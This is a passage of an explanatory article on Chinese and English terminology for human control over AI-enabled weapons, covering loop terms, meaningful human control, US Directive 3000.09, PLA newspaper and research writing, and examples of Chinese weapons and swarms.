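# Chinese terms and concepts for human control over AI-enabled weapons

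## The English concepts, the Chinese vocabulary and who uses it

Since the mid-2010s, governments, armed forces and campaigners have argued about how much of an attack people may leave to a machine. Much of that debate is in English and uses terms such as "human in the loop" and "meaningful human control". China takes part through its diplomats at the United Nations. The officers and researchers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, which answer to the Communist Party, discuss weapons with artificial intelligence in Chinese and largely for one another. Some of their terms are translated from English, while others come from Chinese policy or military writing and have no settled English equivalent.

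The main diplomatic forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) discusses "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS, 致命性自主武器系统). States have no agreed definition of this term (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so a government can favour a ban on autonomous weapons and still build weapons that its neighbours would call autonomous. Knowing that the English terms commit governments to rather little helps in judging what a Chinese statement commits anyone to.

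### One weapon and three arrangements

Some warships carry a gun that shoots down incoming missiles. Its radar detects an object, and software identifies the object as a missile and selects it as the target. A person or the system then decides to shoot. The gun fires until the target is gone or somebody switches it off.

If a ship's gun fires only after a sailor presses a key, there is a human in the loop (人在回路, literally "person in the circuit"). If it fires by itself while the sailor watches a screen and can stop it, the human is on the loop (人在回路上, which adds 上, "on"). If it fires by itself and nobody can intervene before the shot, the human is out of the loop (人在回路外, which adds 外, "outside").

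These labels mean little unless the speaker says which step of an attack they refer to. If software finds, identifies and selects a target and a sailor then confirms it, the sailor is in the loop only at the moment of firing.

In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (2025), the international relations scholar Ingvild Bode traces weapons of this sort to the 1960s, when navies concluded that crews could not react fast enough to low-flying anti-ship missiles. She lists the American Phalanx, the Russian AK-630M and the French Crotale as systems with "fully automatic" tracking and targeting. The Crotale's operator is on the loop and has a short time to override the software's choice of sensor. Even an operator who must authorise the shot often has only a couple of seconds to do so. A weapon can therefore go from "on the loop" to "out of the loop" without any change to its hardware,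 because the attack comes faster than the operator can think.

Speed is one of three difficulties Bode describes. Operators who only supervise also lose track of the situation, because they have nothing useful to do until they are suddenly overloaded, and they struggle to follow what complex software is doing. She considers such problems factors in air defence failures, including the shooting down of three airliners (in 1988, 2014 and 2020) and two friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. She thinks a person can have the formal power to authorise an attack and still have poor control over it.

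### Four ideas that English speakers run together

The loop terms describe the point at which a weapon is designed to wait for a person or let one interrupt. No treaty attaches a consequence to them, and even official usage is inconsistent. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report carried by NDTV. The new text contrasts "human in the loop" systems, "in which a human initiates actions", with future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". But a human can initiate an action without approving the target, for example by launching a weapon that then finds its own.

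Meaningful human control (有意义的人类控制) is a proposal about what the law should require. The British organisation Article 36, named after the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons, began promoting the phrase in 2013. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes developed it in a briefing paper for the CCW's expert meeting of April 2016. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also brought a paper to that meeting, published in Chinese as *红十字国际委员会关于自主武器系统的观点* (2016) ("Views of the ICRC on autonomous weapon systems"). It reported broad agreement that people must keep control over weapons and the use of force. But nobody had settled what would make that control “有意义”、“适当”或“有效” ("meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective"), or whether the reason for keeping it was legal, ethical, operational or political.

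The ICRC paper does list what people had suggested as ingredients:

- the weapon behaves predictably and reliably in the setting where its users expect to use it;
- people can intervene during development, deployment and use;
- they understand the weapon and have accurate information about its surroundings;
- somebody answers for what it does after activation.

Requiring meaningful control is different from requiring a person to press a button. A sailor who presses "fire" without understanding the radar picture is in the loop but arguably lacks meaningful control. People may, however, control a weapon reasonably well without approving each shot, if they have limited it to one task, one kind of target, a small area and a short time. According to the ICRC, human control over the autonomous weapons then in service consisted largely of such limits, along with supervision and the ability to switch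 the weapons off. Nearly a decade later, Bode still found it unclear what quality of control was required, and Chinese scholars have their own debate about it.

The United States policy phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" comes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest known text of Directive 3000.09. The directive's glossary has no entry for "appropriate" or "human judgment", but it defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator can override, so the ship's gun with a sailor on the loop is autonomous in American usage.

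A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The Department of Defense counts a particular flight of enemy aircraft as a specific group, but not a type of tank. By that test, launching a munition to search an area for any radar of a given model would not count as selecting a target. The weapon itself may still track and prioritise targets and time the shot. The two classes therefore differ in whether a human selects the targets, although most people who hear "human in the loop" probably imagine a human firing the weapon.

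Some homing missiles count as semi-autonomous only because of how crews use them. The Department of Defense classifies a "fire and forget" missile as semi-autonomous if it relies on tactics and procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker detects only the chosen targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* criticizes people for using "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" interchangeably, and classifying missiles by how they are used is one reason for this confusion.

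The directive requires testing, usable controls and, for many autonomous weapons, two rounds of approval by senior officials, one before formal development and one before fielding. The Department of Defense exempts several classes from that review, including supervised systems that defend a crewed ship or a base against sudden or massed attack, provided that they select and engage objects and not people. The directive does not cover mines or cyber capabilities. It bans no particular weapon, as an official quoted by Breaking Defense stressed at its 2023 release.

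Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version of DoD Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, and the department reissued it in January 2023. The 2012 text, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), refers to "human operators", while the 2023 text refers only to "operators". This changes little, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that President Trump ordered an update on 5 June 2026, to be completed within 90 days and followed by yearly reviews. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) still treated the 2023 text as current that month. The deadline passed on 3 September, but it is unconfirmed whether the department issued a new version, so the 2023 wording is the safest baseline.

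The directive legally binds only the department's officials and officers. Another administration can rewrite it, and no foreign state can invoke it. The analyst Elsa Kania (2020), in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, knew of no Chinese counterpart.

Human-machine interaction (人机交互) is a negotiators' term. The GGE's guiding principles of 2019 refer to the quality of this interaction, and Bode classes them as soft, voluntary norms. The term covers any exchange between people and a system, from programming it to switching it off, and that breadth probably made it easier for states to accept than "control". In Chinese, 人机交互 is also the usual name of the computing field that studies screens, keyboards and voice commands, so an engineering article that uses the term repeatedly may have nothing to do with the ethics of force.

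The four concepts give different results for the ship's gun in its self-firing mode. The gun does not meet a requirement for a human in the loop at firing. It may meet a standard of meaningful human control if its limits are tight and its crew understands it. Under American policy, it is an autonomous weapon that can skip the senior review. There is also human-machine interaction, since the sailor has a screen. Someone who reports that the gun "has human control" could have any of these concepts in mind.

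None of the four is a treaty rule. International humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, does bind states, and the ICRC argues that its duties fall on people and cannot pass to a machine. The ICRC also considers some human control over attacks inherent in three of the law's principles: distinction (telling fighters from civilians), proportionality and precaution. The law does not specify how much control is needed.

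The CCW's members took a step towards specifying human control on 21 November 2026. They gave government experts two years to develop an instrument on LAWS and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel had diluted the text, according to CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). For now, a government can reject or praise "meaningful human control" without breaking a treaty or taking on a new duty.

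### The Red Cross definition in two languages

Because states have no common definition, many writers borrow the ICRC's. In its 2021 English position, which Bode quotes, the ICRC describes autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". The fuller Chinese version of 2016 begins with “任何在关键功能上具有自主性的武器系统” ("any weapon system with autonomy in its critical functions"). In this definition, the two critical functions are 独立选定目标 ("independently select targets"), which covers searching, detecting, identifying and tracking, and 发起攻击 ("launch an attack"), which covers using force, neutralising, damaging and destroying.

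The Chinese condition is 无需人类干预, "without needing human intervention". A weapon that can operate without a person meets it, even if a person is watching. In this respect the definition is similar to the American one and very different from the five characteristics that China has put forward at the United Nations, which describe a far more extreme machine.

The ICRC deliberately chose a definition broad enough to include missile defences and some loitering munitions (weapons that circle over an area until they find something to hit), so that lawyers can learn from systems that already exist. Some participants wanted a narrower definition that would separate "highly automated" (高度自动化) weapons from "autonomous" (自主) ones. Many experts replied that no clear technical line separates the two and that both raise the same legal and ethical questions. Even so, a translator who swaps the two Chinese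 terms changes the claim.

### The Chinese words

| Chinese | Literal sense | Usual English | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 自主 (zìzhǔ) | self-master | autonomous | Reading it as machine autonomy in industrial policy, where it means home-grown: 自主可控 is "domestically developed and controllable" |
| 自动 (zìdòng) | self-moving | automatic | "Autonomous", though a machine that repeats a fixed routine is also 自动 |
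| 无人 (wúrén) | no person | unmanned, uncrewed | "Autonomous", though a pilot on the ground may be flying the aircraft |
| 智能 (zhìnéng) | wisdom and ability | intelligent, smart | "Autonomous", though software that only sorts images for an analyst is also 智能 |
| 控制 (kòngzhì) | hold and restrain | control | Assuming that a person does it: in 自动控制, "automatic control", a machine does |
| 干预 (gānyù) | step into | intervention | "Control", though a power to interrupt is much less than a power to direct |
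| 监督 (jiāndū) | watch and oversee | supervision, oversight | Assuming that the supervisor can stop the weapon; also confusing it with 监控 (jiānkòng), "monitoring" or "surveillance" |
| 决策 (juécè) | decide on a plan | decision-making | "The decision to fire", when the writer may mean planning at headquarters |

The suffix 化 (huà) works like "-ize" and turns several of these words into processes. 智能化 becomes the awkward English "intelligentized", as in intelligentized warfare (智能化战争), the PLA's name for war in which AI is built into weapons, command and decision-making. Kania found that Chinese strategists and military scientists write about "AI weapons" (人工智能武器) or "intelligentized weapons" (智能化武器) more often than "autonomous weapons" (自主武器). She calls the difference subtle but potentially significant, since it emphasizes the weapon's intelligence. Some researchers also grade systems by "levels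 of intelligence" (智能等级). These grades do not show how much control a human has, since a highly intelligent missile may still need human approval to strike, while a simple mine explodes without it.

The PLA's official dictionary shows how the terms can mislead. Its 2011 edition defines an AI weapon, in Kania's translation, as one that "utilizes AI to pursue, distinguish, and destroy enemy targets automatically". But a weapon that distinguishes and destroys targets by itself would be autonomous, not just automatic, under Directive 3000.09. The entry also lists decision-assistance systems among the usual components, which suggests that a person may be involved in decisions. It is unclear from the definition whether a person must approve the attack.

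### Which Chinese sources prove what

The sources that use these terms differ widely in authority. China publishes no official ranking of them, but a workable order puts the state first, then the army as an institution, then individuals and sellers.

Defence white papers, national plans and the statements diplomats submit at the United Nations are the most authoritative sources. They show what the state is prepared to say in its own name. The State Council's AI plan of July 2017, for example, called for AI in military command decisions, which shows that the government wanted it there. Such papers do not show how a given weapon works or what orders its operators have. Kania also gives a reason to read them with caution. In April 2018 China's delegation spoke of banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but defined them so narrowly that the ban would miss what most armies, including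 the PLA, were developing.

PLA doctrine and dictionaries come next. They show how the army teaches its officers to use a term, and they may be a better guide than a diplomat's speech to what a Chinese commander would do. But there is little of this material. When Kania wrote in 2020, the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, had released no policy or strategy on military AI, and the PLA had published nothing on how it tests AI-enabled weapons. A 2011 dictionary entry is official, but it is old and is not an order.

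Military newspapers rank third. The most important is the *PLA Daily* (解放军报), the Central Military Commission's paper. An unsigned editorial there comes close to an institutional view. A signed article by an officer shows only that the idea was acceptable in print and that other officers were likely to encounter it, but foreign readers often quote such articles as if the PLA had adopted the idea.

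Law professors and researchers at military universities use academic articles to explain what "control" ought to mean, which white papers seldom do. Kania describes the Academy of Military Science, the National Defense University and the National University of Defense Technology as authoritative institutions, so work from them deserves more weight than an essay from elsewhere, though it still expresses the author's own view. Such authors do disagree in print, which is decent evidence that no one above them has settled the question.

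Company brochures come last. They are written for buyers and prove only that a manufacturer advertised a function. In November 2019 the US defense secretary, Mark Esper, warned that Chinese firms were selling drones to the Middle East "advertised as capable of full autonomy". Kania thinks he meant a product made by the company Ziyan. She also notes that nobody can tell from a drone's appearance how much it does by itself and how much by remote control.

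Companies can quickly change how they describe human control over a weapon. Bode recounts that the Turkish firm STM had advertised its Kargu-2 loitering munition as having "both autonomous and manual modes". In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used it to attack militias without human supervision. STM then insisted that an operator performs every mission, "in line with the Man-in-the-Loop principle".

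## "Human in the loop" (人在回路) in Chinese military writing and weapon descriptions

STM's "Man-in-the-Loop principle" was a promise about who decides to attack. Chinese engineers also use 人在回路 for more routine human involvement, such as an operator steering a missile by watching its camera feed or a pilot using a simulator. In a newer sense, the one that matters for arms control, the phrase means that a person must approve what an AI system proposes. Searching Chinese journals for the phrase will also return many papers on image processing and flight simulation that do not use it in this newer sense.

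### Steering a missile by its camera

回路 (huílù) is an ordinary engineering word for a circuit or control loop. In a control loop, a device repeatedly measures what a machine is doing, compares that with what the machine should be doing and corrects the difference. A person who does some of the measuring or correcting is in the loop. Writers also use 人在环 and 人在环路, where 环 (huán) means "ring" or "loop". The choice of term does not indicate how much authority the person has.

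The term "human in the loop" is most literal for missiles whose gunner is part of the guidance system. Jacobs (1989), in *The Fiberoptic Guided Missile (FOG-M)*, described one that the US Army had built as a demonstration. A television camera in the missile's nose sends pictures down an optical fibre, which unreels behind the missile as it flies. The gunner, hidden in the launch vehicle, picks a target on a video screen and locks the missile onto it. The Chinese arms maker Norinco builds a similar fibre-optic missile, the HJ-10 or Red Arrow 10, with a range of about 10 kilometres.

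光电成像末制导智能化技术研究与展望 ("Intelligent technology for electro-optical imaging terminal guidance: research and prospects"), a May 2023 survey of missile seekers by Yu Junting, Li Shaoyi and colleagues, uses the Chinese phrase in this sense. Yu gives his affiliation as Unit 93184 in Beijing, the style of name that PLA units use in public, and Li works at Northwestern Polytechnical University. The survey covers the last stretch of a missile's flight, when its own sensor looks for the target. Yu and his colleagues write that foreign anti-ship missiles generally acquire and track a ship through “人在回路与智能信息处理融合” ("a fusion of human in the loop and intelligent information processing"), and they use the same words for missiles aimed at targets on land.

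Yu and colleagues divide the software's share of the work into three phases. At long range, it must distinguish a ship from waves, glare and the horizon. Closer in, it must keep tracking that ship despite smoke, islands and other vessels. In the final approach, it looks for a vulnerable part, such as the command island or the vertical launchers. They don't specify which of these tasks the person does, so even when 人在回路 is used in this literal sense, a reader can't tell from the term whether the operator chose the ship or only corrected the aim.

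The paper's description of missiles that attack aircraft does not include a human operator. These missiles work by “自主捕获、自动识别与跟踪” ("autonomous acquisition, automatic identification and tracking"). According to the paper, the sky is a simpler background than sea or land, but aircraft move faster and manoeuvre harder, so the processing has to keep up in real time. An operator watching a video feed would presumably be too slow. The paper presents the move away from a human operator as a difference between targets and does not treat it as needing justification.

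The ratings also show why a Chinese "level of intelligence" is a poor guide to human involvement. The American AIM-9X air-to-air missile is rated "weak" although its seeker works without a person, while Israel's Sea Breaker is rated "strong" and has a data link for an operator.

### A pilot in the simulator

*Design of simulation system for UGVs based on human-in-the-loop* (Zhang, Liang and Zhang, February 2022), a paper on uncrewed ground vehicles, uses 人在回路 in its title. All three worked at the University of Science and Technology Beijing, a civilian university. This kind of simulation models the vehicle and its surroundings on a computer but uses a real person's reactions, because human behaviour is difficult to model.

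The practice is older than that, although engineers had other names for it. *Integrated Fire Control Simulation Systems* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 1993), submitted in November 1990, describes a “人-机-火控系统大闭环” ("large closed loop of person, aircraft and fire-control system") in a simulated combat aircraft. The Chinese researchers then replaced the pilot with a fuzzy controller, software that follows graded rules of thumb, because this made the set-up simpler and cheaper. They didn't need to defend taking the human out of the loop, because no real aircraft or enemy was involved.

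Sun and Chen (1995), in *Pilot-Vehicle Semi-Physical Simulation Study of Decoupling Control for Aircraft TF/TA Penetration*, called their method 人机半物理仿真 ("human-machine semi-physical simulation"), which combines people, real equipment and computer models. They studied how turbulence affects an aircraft flying low to evade air defences, and found that a new control law helped. It kept the aircraft's different motions from disturbing one another, which lightened the pilot's work. The pilot served both as an operator and as a means of measuring handling and comfort.

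Translation obscures some of this history. *The Flight Training Simulator and its Error Analysis* uses "man in the loop" in its English abstract but only 人-机系统 ("human-machine system") in its Chinese abstract. A search for 人在回路 would miss the paper, while a search in English would suggest a Chinese phrase that the paper does not use.

Equipment can also be "in the loop". Engineers use 硬件在环 ("hardware in the loop") to describe connecting real equipment to a simulated system. In *Design and Application of Experiment Training Stand for Hydraulic System*, trainees practise on real hydraulic parts joined to virtual ones, which avoids breaking the actual machinery. *Review on pilot-in-the-loop modeling techniques facing integrated operation* (Wei, Yang et al., 2024) uses 飞行员在环 ("pilot in the loop"), which follows the same grammatical pattern. In *Evolution and development of "man-in-loop" in aerodynamic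 optimization design*, the loop is a design process in which an engineer guides an algorithm that searches for a better aircraft shape. The paper discusses whether AI could take over from the engineer, so "replacing the human in the loop" here means designing a wing with less help from engineers.

The order in which these meanings arose is only partly clear. The simulated cockpit of 1990 is the earliest dated Chinese example, but its description refers to a closed loop and does not contain the phrase 人在回路. By 2013 Chinese infrared engineers were applying the idea to automatic target recognition. When the phrase first appeared is unknown. Missile designers publish less than simulator designers, so operators may have been steering Chinese missiles by video well before anyone wrote about it. Both technical meanings seem to be older than the Chinese discussion of whether a commander must approve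 an AI system's decision.

Neither technical meaning has moral content, because each describes only where a person's signals enter a system. An operator who steers a missile into a hospital is still in the loop. Yu and colleagues list civilian ships and vehicles alongside smoke, decoys and reflections as things that make a target hard to pick out and track, which is normal for a paper on seekers. The use of 人在回路 in such a paper is therefore not evidence that its authors accept a duty to keep people in control of force.

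### From steering to deciding

The same survey's description of the Sea Breaker combines the two ideas. The missile's software can pick out the real target among similar objects, and the data link supports “‘人在回路’的实时决策” ("'human in the loop' real-time decision-making") as well as mission planning. Here the person makes decisions as well as steering. However, 支持 ("supports") describes a feature that the buyer may use, and the survey doesn't say that the missile has to wait for a person.

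They also describe a clearer case of approval, which an English speaker would call a human in the loop, though they don't use the phrase. An AI system on Russia's Su-35 fighter combines data from the radar and other sensors, calculates the best flight and combat plan and then, in their words, “提交给飞行员决策” ("submits it to the pilot for a decision").

The English debate reached Chinese military academics partly through Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, which sorts weapons by whether people are in, on or out of the loop. Zhu Qichao and Long Kun (2019), both at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, reviewed it at length in the *China International Strategy Review*. They said its central question was whether “战场上生死攸关的决策权” ("the power to make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield") should pass to machines. Their verb for the transfer is 让渡 ("to cede"), which is used for rights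 and powers, not for tasks such as steering. They thought Scharre's position had its limits but recommended the book as a contribution to the Chinese discussion.

It is unclear how often PLA officers use 人在回路 to describe a commander approving an AI system's decision. In the passages below, officers and other contributors to military newspapers describe such arrangements with words like "supervision", "judgement" and "final decision". Searching only for 人在回路 would therefore miss some evidence of what the PLA thinks about humans in the loop.

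### The person's place in a faster war

Speed is the main argument against waiting for people. In a PLA Daily (2021) article of 18 May, a contributor traced the shrinking of the OODA cycle, the American term for the sequence "observe, orient, decide, act":

- about three days in the 1991 Gulf War;
- about three hours in Kosovo in 1999;
- 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001;
- 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003;
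- almost no delay in the Nagorno-Karabakh conflict of 2020, where drones both found and struck targets.

The contributor concluded that war was entering an age of “秒杀” ("killing in seconds") and that decisions based only on commanders' experience already looked “愚钝迟缓” ("dull and slow").

The 2020 figure is compatible with a human in the loop at every shot. A drone that carries both a camera and a missile shortens the cycle because nobody has to pass the target to another unit, but a remote pilot can still fire the missile. The complaint about slowness is aimed at commanders who rely solely on (单纯依靠) experience, so it does not rule out a commander who uses software. If the cycle became shorter than human reaction time, however, a military would have to give up either human approval of each shot or some of the speed.

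A year earlier, another contributor had described that outcome as a danger, writing in the PLA Daily of 7 May 2020 that AI was spreading from tactics to strategic decisions and that “人的监督作用存在极大弱化甚至退出的可能” ("human supervision may weaken greatly or even drop out"). In the article's scenario of a fully automated battlefield, AI systems lock onto targets ranging from missile silos to aircraft carriers as soon as war begins, then devise fast, precise strikes. This speed leaves the opponent less time to respond, which gives each side more reason to attack first. If strategic decisions are autonomous too, a misjudgement could be devastating.

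The contributor does not expect good sense to prevent this, because no great power dares to fall behind its rivals. All of them press on with systems whose robustness they can't guarantee, in what the article calls a prisoner's dilemma (囚徒困境). Several AI systems on one battlefield may also interfere with each other, and enemies can feed them poisoned data. The article's word for the human role is 监督 ("supervision"), so the control the contributor fears losing is already the weaker kind, closer to a human on the loop than to one who must approve each attack.

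Other contributors want to combine people and software, but differ over the stage at which a person should be involved. One of them, writing in the PLA Daily (18 March 2021), described precision strikes as a sequence of finding and identifying a target, tracking it, firing and assessing the result. AI would search reconnaissance and open-source data, recognise people from biometric features and predict their movements. Its results would then be combined with “人的思维认知和经验判断” ("human thinking and experienced judgement") to pick out the core of the enemy's command system and other key targets. Human judgement is used at the start of the sequence, to choose what is worth attacking. This role is more demanding than confirming a shot at a target that software has already selected, but it leaves open who gives the order to fire.

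CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021), a newsletter from an American defence research organisation, describes a November 2021 article on training officers whose author expected AI to cut the OODA cycle to seconds. Machines would gradually take the lead in carrying out operations, while people would remain responsible for planning, final decisions and top-level control. It is hard to see how a commander could make a "final decision" about each attack within seconds, so the author probably meant decisions about the plan, with machines carrying out the rest. The article's advice that officers run large numbers of simulations and use them to adjust the AI systems' algorithms and rules fits this reading, because much of the officers' influence would then come before the fighting starts.

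The preference for something like a human on the loop is clearest in a 20 April article on mixed groups of crewed and uncrewed vehicles (PLA Daily, 2023). The contributor wants uncrewed vehicles to carry out orders from the crewed ones “相对自主地” ("relatively autonomously"). People would set the starting point, the end point and the constraints along the way, while the uncrewed vehicles kept formation and avoided threats by themselves. The contributor says that current uncrewed vehicles have low intelligence and little autonomy, which is a problem in complex, fast-changing combat. The autonomy in this passage concerns movement and the execution of orders, so it would be a stretch to read it as a call for machines that choose their own targets.

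An article on drones at sea on the PLA's website China Military Online, which CNA also summarised, called for drones to coordinate with crewed aircraft, ships and missile forces before an operation and to act independently if they lost contact. An enemy could cause that loss of contact by jamming, leaving a drone without the person on the loop. "Act independently" could mean flying home, continuing to search or attacking. A rule about human control that doesn't cover lost contact omits one of the most likely situations in a naval war.

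Other Chinese writers and officials insist on the human role. In November 2017, Zhang Fengpo published 军事智能要突出人的作用 ("Military intelligence must give prominence to the role of people"). The Taiwanese scholar Hsieh Yu-lin (2020) cites the article in a study of PLA thinking for Taiwan's air force journal. However, a "role" can be anything from approving strikes to writing software.

The Chinese government has recently taken a firmer line. On 11 March 2026 Senior Colonel Jiang Bin, the defence ministry's spokesman, answered a question about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of AI and about American operations against Venezuela and Iran. He objected to 让算法掌控人的生杀大权 ("letting algorithms hold the power of life and death over people"), which he said would erode ethical restraint and accountability in war. The ministry's English headline for the statement is *Human Primacy Must Be Upheld in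 Military Applications of AI* (2026), where "human primacy" translates 由人主导 ("led by people").

As a government statement, this has more authority than any newspaper article quoted above, but it is less specific than most of them. An officer who sets the limits and then lets the machines carry on, without approving each shot, could reasonably claim to lead the operation. Jiang was also criticising another country's forces, and so had no need to explain what Chinese operators must do.

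Kania suggests two reasons for keeping people involved that have little to do with ethics. The first is that the systems weren't good enough in 2020 to run by themselves, so she expected the PLA to keep humans in or on the loop in the near term. The second is that Chinese leaders have long wanted centralised control of the army and may be reluctant to hand decisions to individual officers, let alone machines, for fear of weakening the Party's "absolute command". She found no clear evidence that the PLA was keener than other armed forces to remove people from decisions, but she thought it might put convenience before safety if having a person in the loop became a liability in combat.

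Her political argument seems more durable than the technical one, which better software will weaken. A party that distrusts independent commanders has no obvious motive to let weapons act independently. But the political argument applies mainly to high-level decisions, because the Party can keep firm control over whether to start a campaign and still let a missile choose between two ships. The Japanese defence researcher Iida Masafumi found a similar split in PLA writing. His *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (2022) reports that AI and officers are expected to share command decisions. The Japanese version adds that people would withdraw from the front to the rear, where they would decide strategy and command campaigns.

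Much of this writing is forecasting. In *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) describe the PLA as imagining a future battlefield dominated by AI and autonomy. Hsieh judged in 2020 that the PLA was still at an early stage of observing, exploring and testing. Such forecasts are therefore weak evidence of the orders drone crews receive today.

### Who picks the target on Chinese weapons

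In a 2020 survey of Chinese weapons, Kania found no direct evidence that the PLA had formally fielded one that fully met its own dictionary's definition of an AI weapon. In 2023, Yu and colleagues wrote that nobody in China or abroad had yet produced a guided weapon that was “真正意义上的完全智能化” ("fully intelligent in the true sense"). Designers and sellers still call weapons intelligent or autonomous, so it is worth checking which function they mean.

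The GJ-1 is an armed reconnaissance drone of the PLA Air Force. Kania reports that its designer called it "highly intelligent" and said it could land by itself in unexpected conditions. The designer's remarks do not cover who selects a target, who fires or who can call off an attack. Kania credits the air force's advanced drones with limited autonomy and says that some could be modified from remote control to greater autonomy. A remote crew therefore probably does all three jobs on the GJ-1, but this is an inference from the type of aircraft. The same caution applies to its successor, the GJ-2.

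A senior missile designer at the state-owned company CASIC was more explicit about human control, although he was talking about missiles that did not exist yet. Future cruise missiles, he said, would have "a very high level of AI and autonomy". Commanders would be able to control them in real time, fire and forget them, or give them extra tasks in flight. The person's position depends on which of these the commander chooses:

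| How the commander uses the missile | Who selects the target | Who fires | Who can abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time control | Presumably the commander, who can also change it | The commander orders the launch | Presumably the commander, while the link works |
| Fire and forget | Unclear: a person before launch, or the missile afterwards | The commander orders the launch | Normally nobody after launch |
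| New tasks in flight | Unclear: the new task may be a target or only an area to search | The commander has already ordered the launch | Unclear, though a link exists |

The same missile can thus have a human in the loop in one use and out of the loop after launch in another. The designer did not say what would happen if jamming cut the link during real-time control, or whether the missile could look for its own target after a fire-and-forget launch. The second point would decide its class under the American directive. CASIC has worked on the software needed for such a search. One of its institutes began research on target recognition with deep learning in 2015, and in 2016 the institute's team held a competition in which companies and universities tried to classify radar targets with AI.

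Foreigners have cited the third weapon most often as proof of Chinese "full autonomy". Esper apparently had it in mind in November 2019, when he said that a product's advertised autonomy included "the ability to conduct targeted strikes". People commonly take the product to be the Blowfish, a small armed helicopter drone made by Ziyan, but in the remark as Kania quotes it, Esper gave neither the product's name nor the seller's Chinese wording. The wording matters because 自主 ("autonomous") can apply to a single function. A drone capable of 自主飞行 ("autonomous flight") may simply follow a route to a point on a map.

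"Targeted strikes" is no clearer. It could mean that an operator chooses a building and the drone flies there and attacks it, or that the drone searches an area and chooses something to attack. Esper's words also leave unclear whether an operator must confirm the shot or can stop it. The claim is good evidence that the American defence secretary was worried about Chinese marketing, but almost worthless as evidence of what a Blowfish does when it finds a person with a rifle.

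Chinese authors make the same kind of claim about American weapons. Writers in both countries tend to use "full autonomy" to describe the other side's weapon at its most independent. Yu and colleagues write that the LRASM anti-ship missile is capable of “完全自主导航和攻击” ("completely autonomous navigation and attack") without outside guidance. They explain how it plans its own route around threats, rejects false targets among a group of ships and compares infrared images with stored ones to find a part to hit. Their account is more informative than Esper's remark because they specify which functions they count as autonomous, but they do not discuss how much a crew restricts the choice of targets before launch.

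Kania's naval examples include the JARI, an uncrewed surface vessel that a shipbuilding subsidiary revealed in 2018, reportedly for the PLA Navy and for export as a warship, and the Marine Lizard (海蜥蜴), which could support amphibious landings. There were also reports of AI-enabled submarines under a classified programme called the 912 Project, but fully autonomous submarines seemed to be a long-term aim. None of this establishes who would authorise a shot from these vessels. Kania also warns that reports in Chinese state media may be meant to mislead foreign readers, so even a detailed description of a robot's autonomy needs support from other sources.

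Drone swarms make the loop terms harder to apply, because one person can't easily approve the actions of dozens of machines that keep reassigning work among themselves. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2024) of the Academy of Military Science studied how missiles might operate within a swarm in *Analysis of Missile Observation, Interaction and Collaboration for UAV Swarm Application*. In the title, 交互 ("interaction") and 协同 ("collaboration") seem to refer mainly to missiles and drones dealing with one another, though the words resemble the terms for relations between people and machines. Their cases come from American projects, including Golden Horde, which adapts existing munitions to work as a swarm. In their summary, they name no Chinese swarm and do not say who would order a swarm to fire.

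Yu and colleagues go further in describing what they want from a future group of guided weapons. Each weapon would act as a sensor for the others. The group would divide up the tasks, plan each member's part to maximise the effect of the strike, and revise the details in flight. If jamming or losses broke the network, the remaining weapons would form several smaller networks and continue. Software would therefore assign the targets. Yu and colleagues do not mention anyone who approves the assignments or can call the group back, although somebody would presumably have launched it.

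The four researchers, three of whom give PLA units as their addresses, also want these weapons to learn during battle and so achieve “自我进化” ("self-evolution"). This engineering ambition does not commit the PLA to building anything, but it is awkward because China's diplomats at the United Nations count "evolution" among the characteristics of an unacceptable autonomous weapon.

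## Human-machine collaboration in PLA thinking on intelligentized warfare

People have fewer jobs when a group of weapons assigns its own targets. PLA authors usually discuss the remaining jobs as human-machine collaboration (人机协同), the division of military work between people and machines so that they perform better together. The term is common in the debate on intelligentized warfare, which Iida followed through the Chinese military press up to early 2020. China's 2015 defence white paper described a rapid shift to "informatized" warfare, which relies on networks and data. The 2019 white paper added that intelligentized warfare was beginning to appear.

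PLA authors use "collaboration" much more loosely than an English speaker may assume, and the word does not guarantee that a person takes part in every decision. They also have at least three other terms for similar arrangements.

### Four terms for people and machines working together

协同 (xiétóng, "act together") is a common term among staff officers for coordinating units. In the PLA Daily of 20 April 2023, Zhao Xiangang and Lü Cong of the PLA's National Defense University describe its traditional form, in which units follow a common plan, reach the battlefield at the appointed time and then work fairly independently. Two units can therefore practice 协同 without either controlling the other.

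On the same page of the newspaper, Chen Jialin, Xu Jun and Li Shan apply 人机协同 to "cognitive confrontation", the effort to shape what an enemy perceives and decides. In their account, machines sort images, audio and video, and separate true information from false. AI also plays the enemy in peacetime tests of battle plans, while the commander tries to outwit the opposing commander. They also want algorithms to help "自主规划作战任务" ("autonomously plan combat tasks") and design the groupings of forces. They do not say who approves these plans and groupings.

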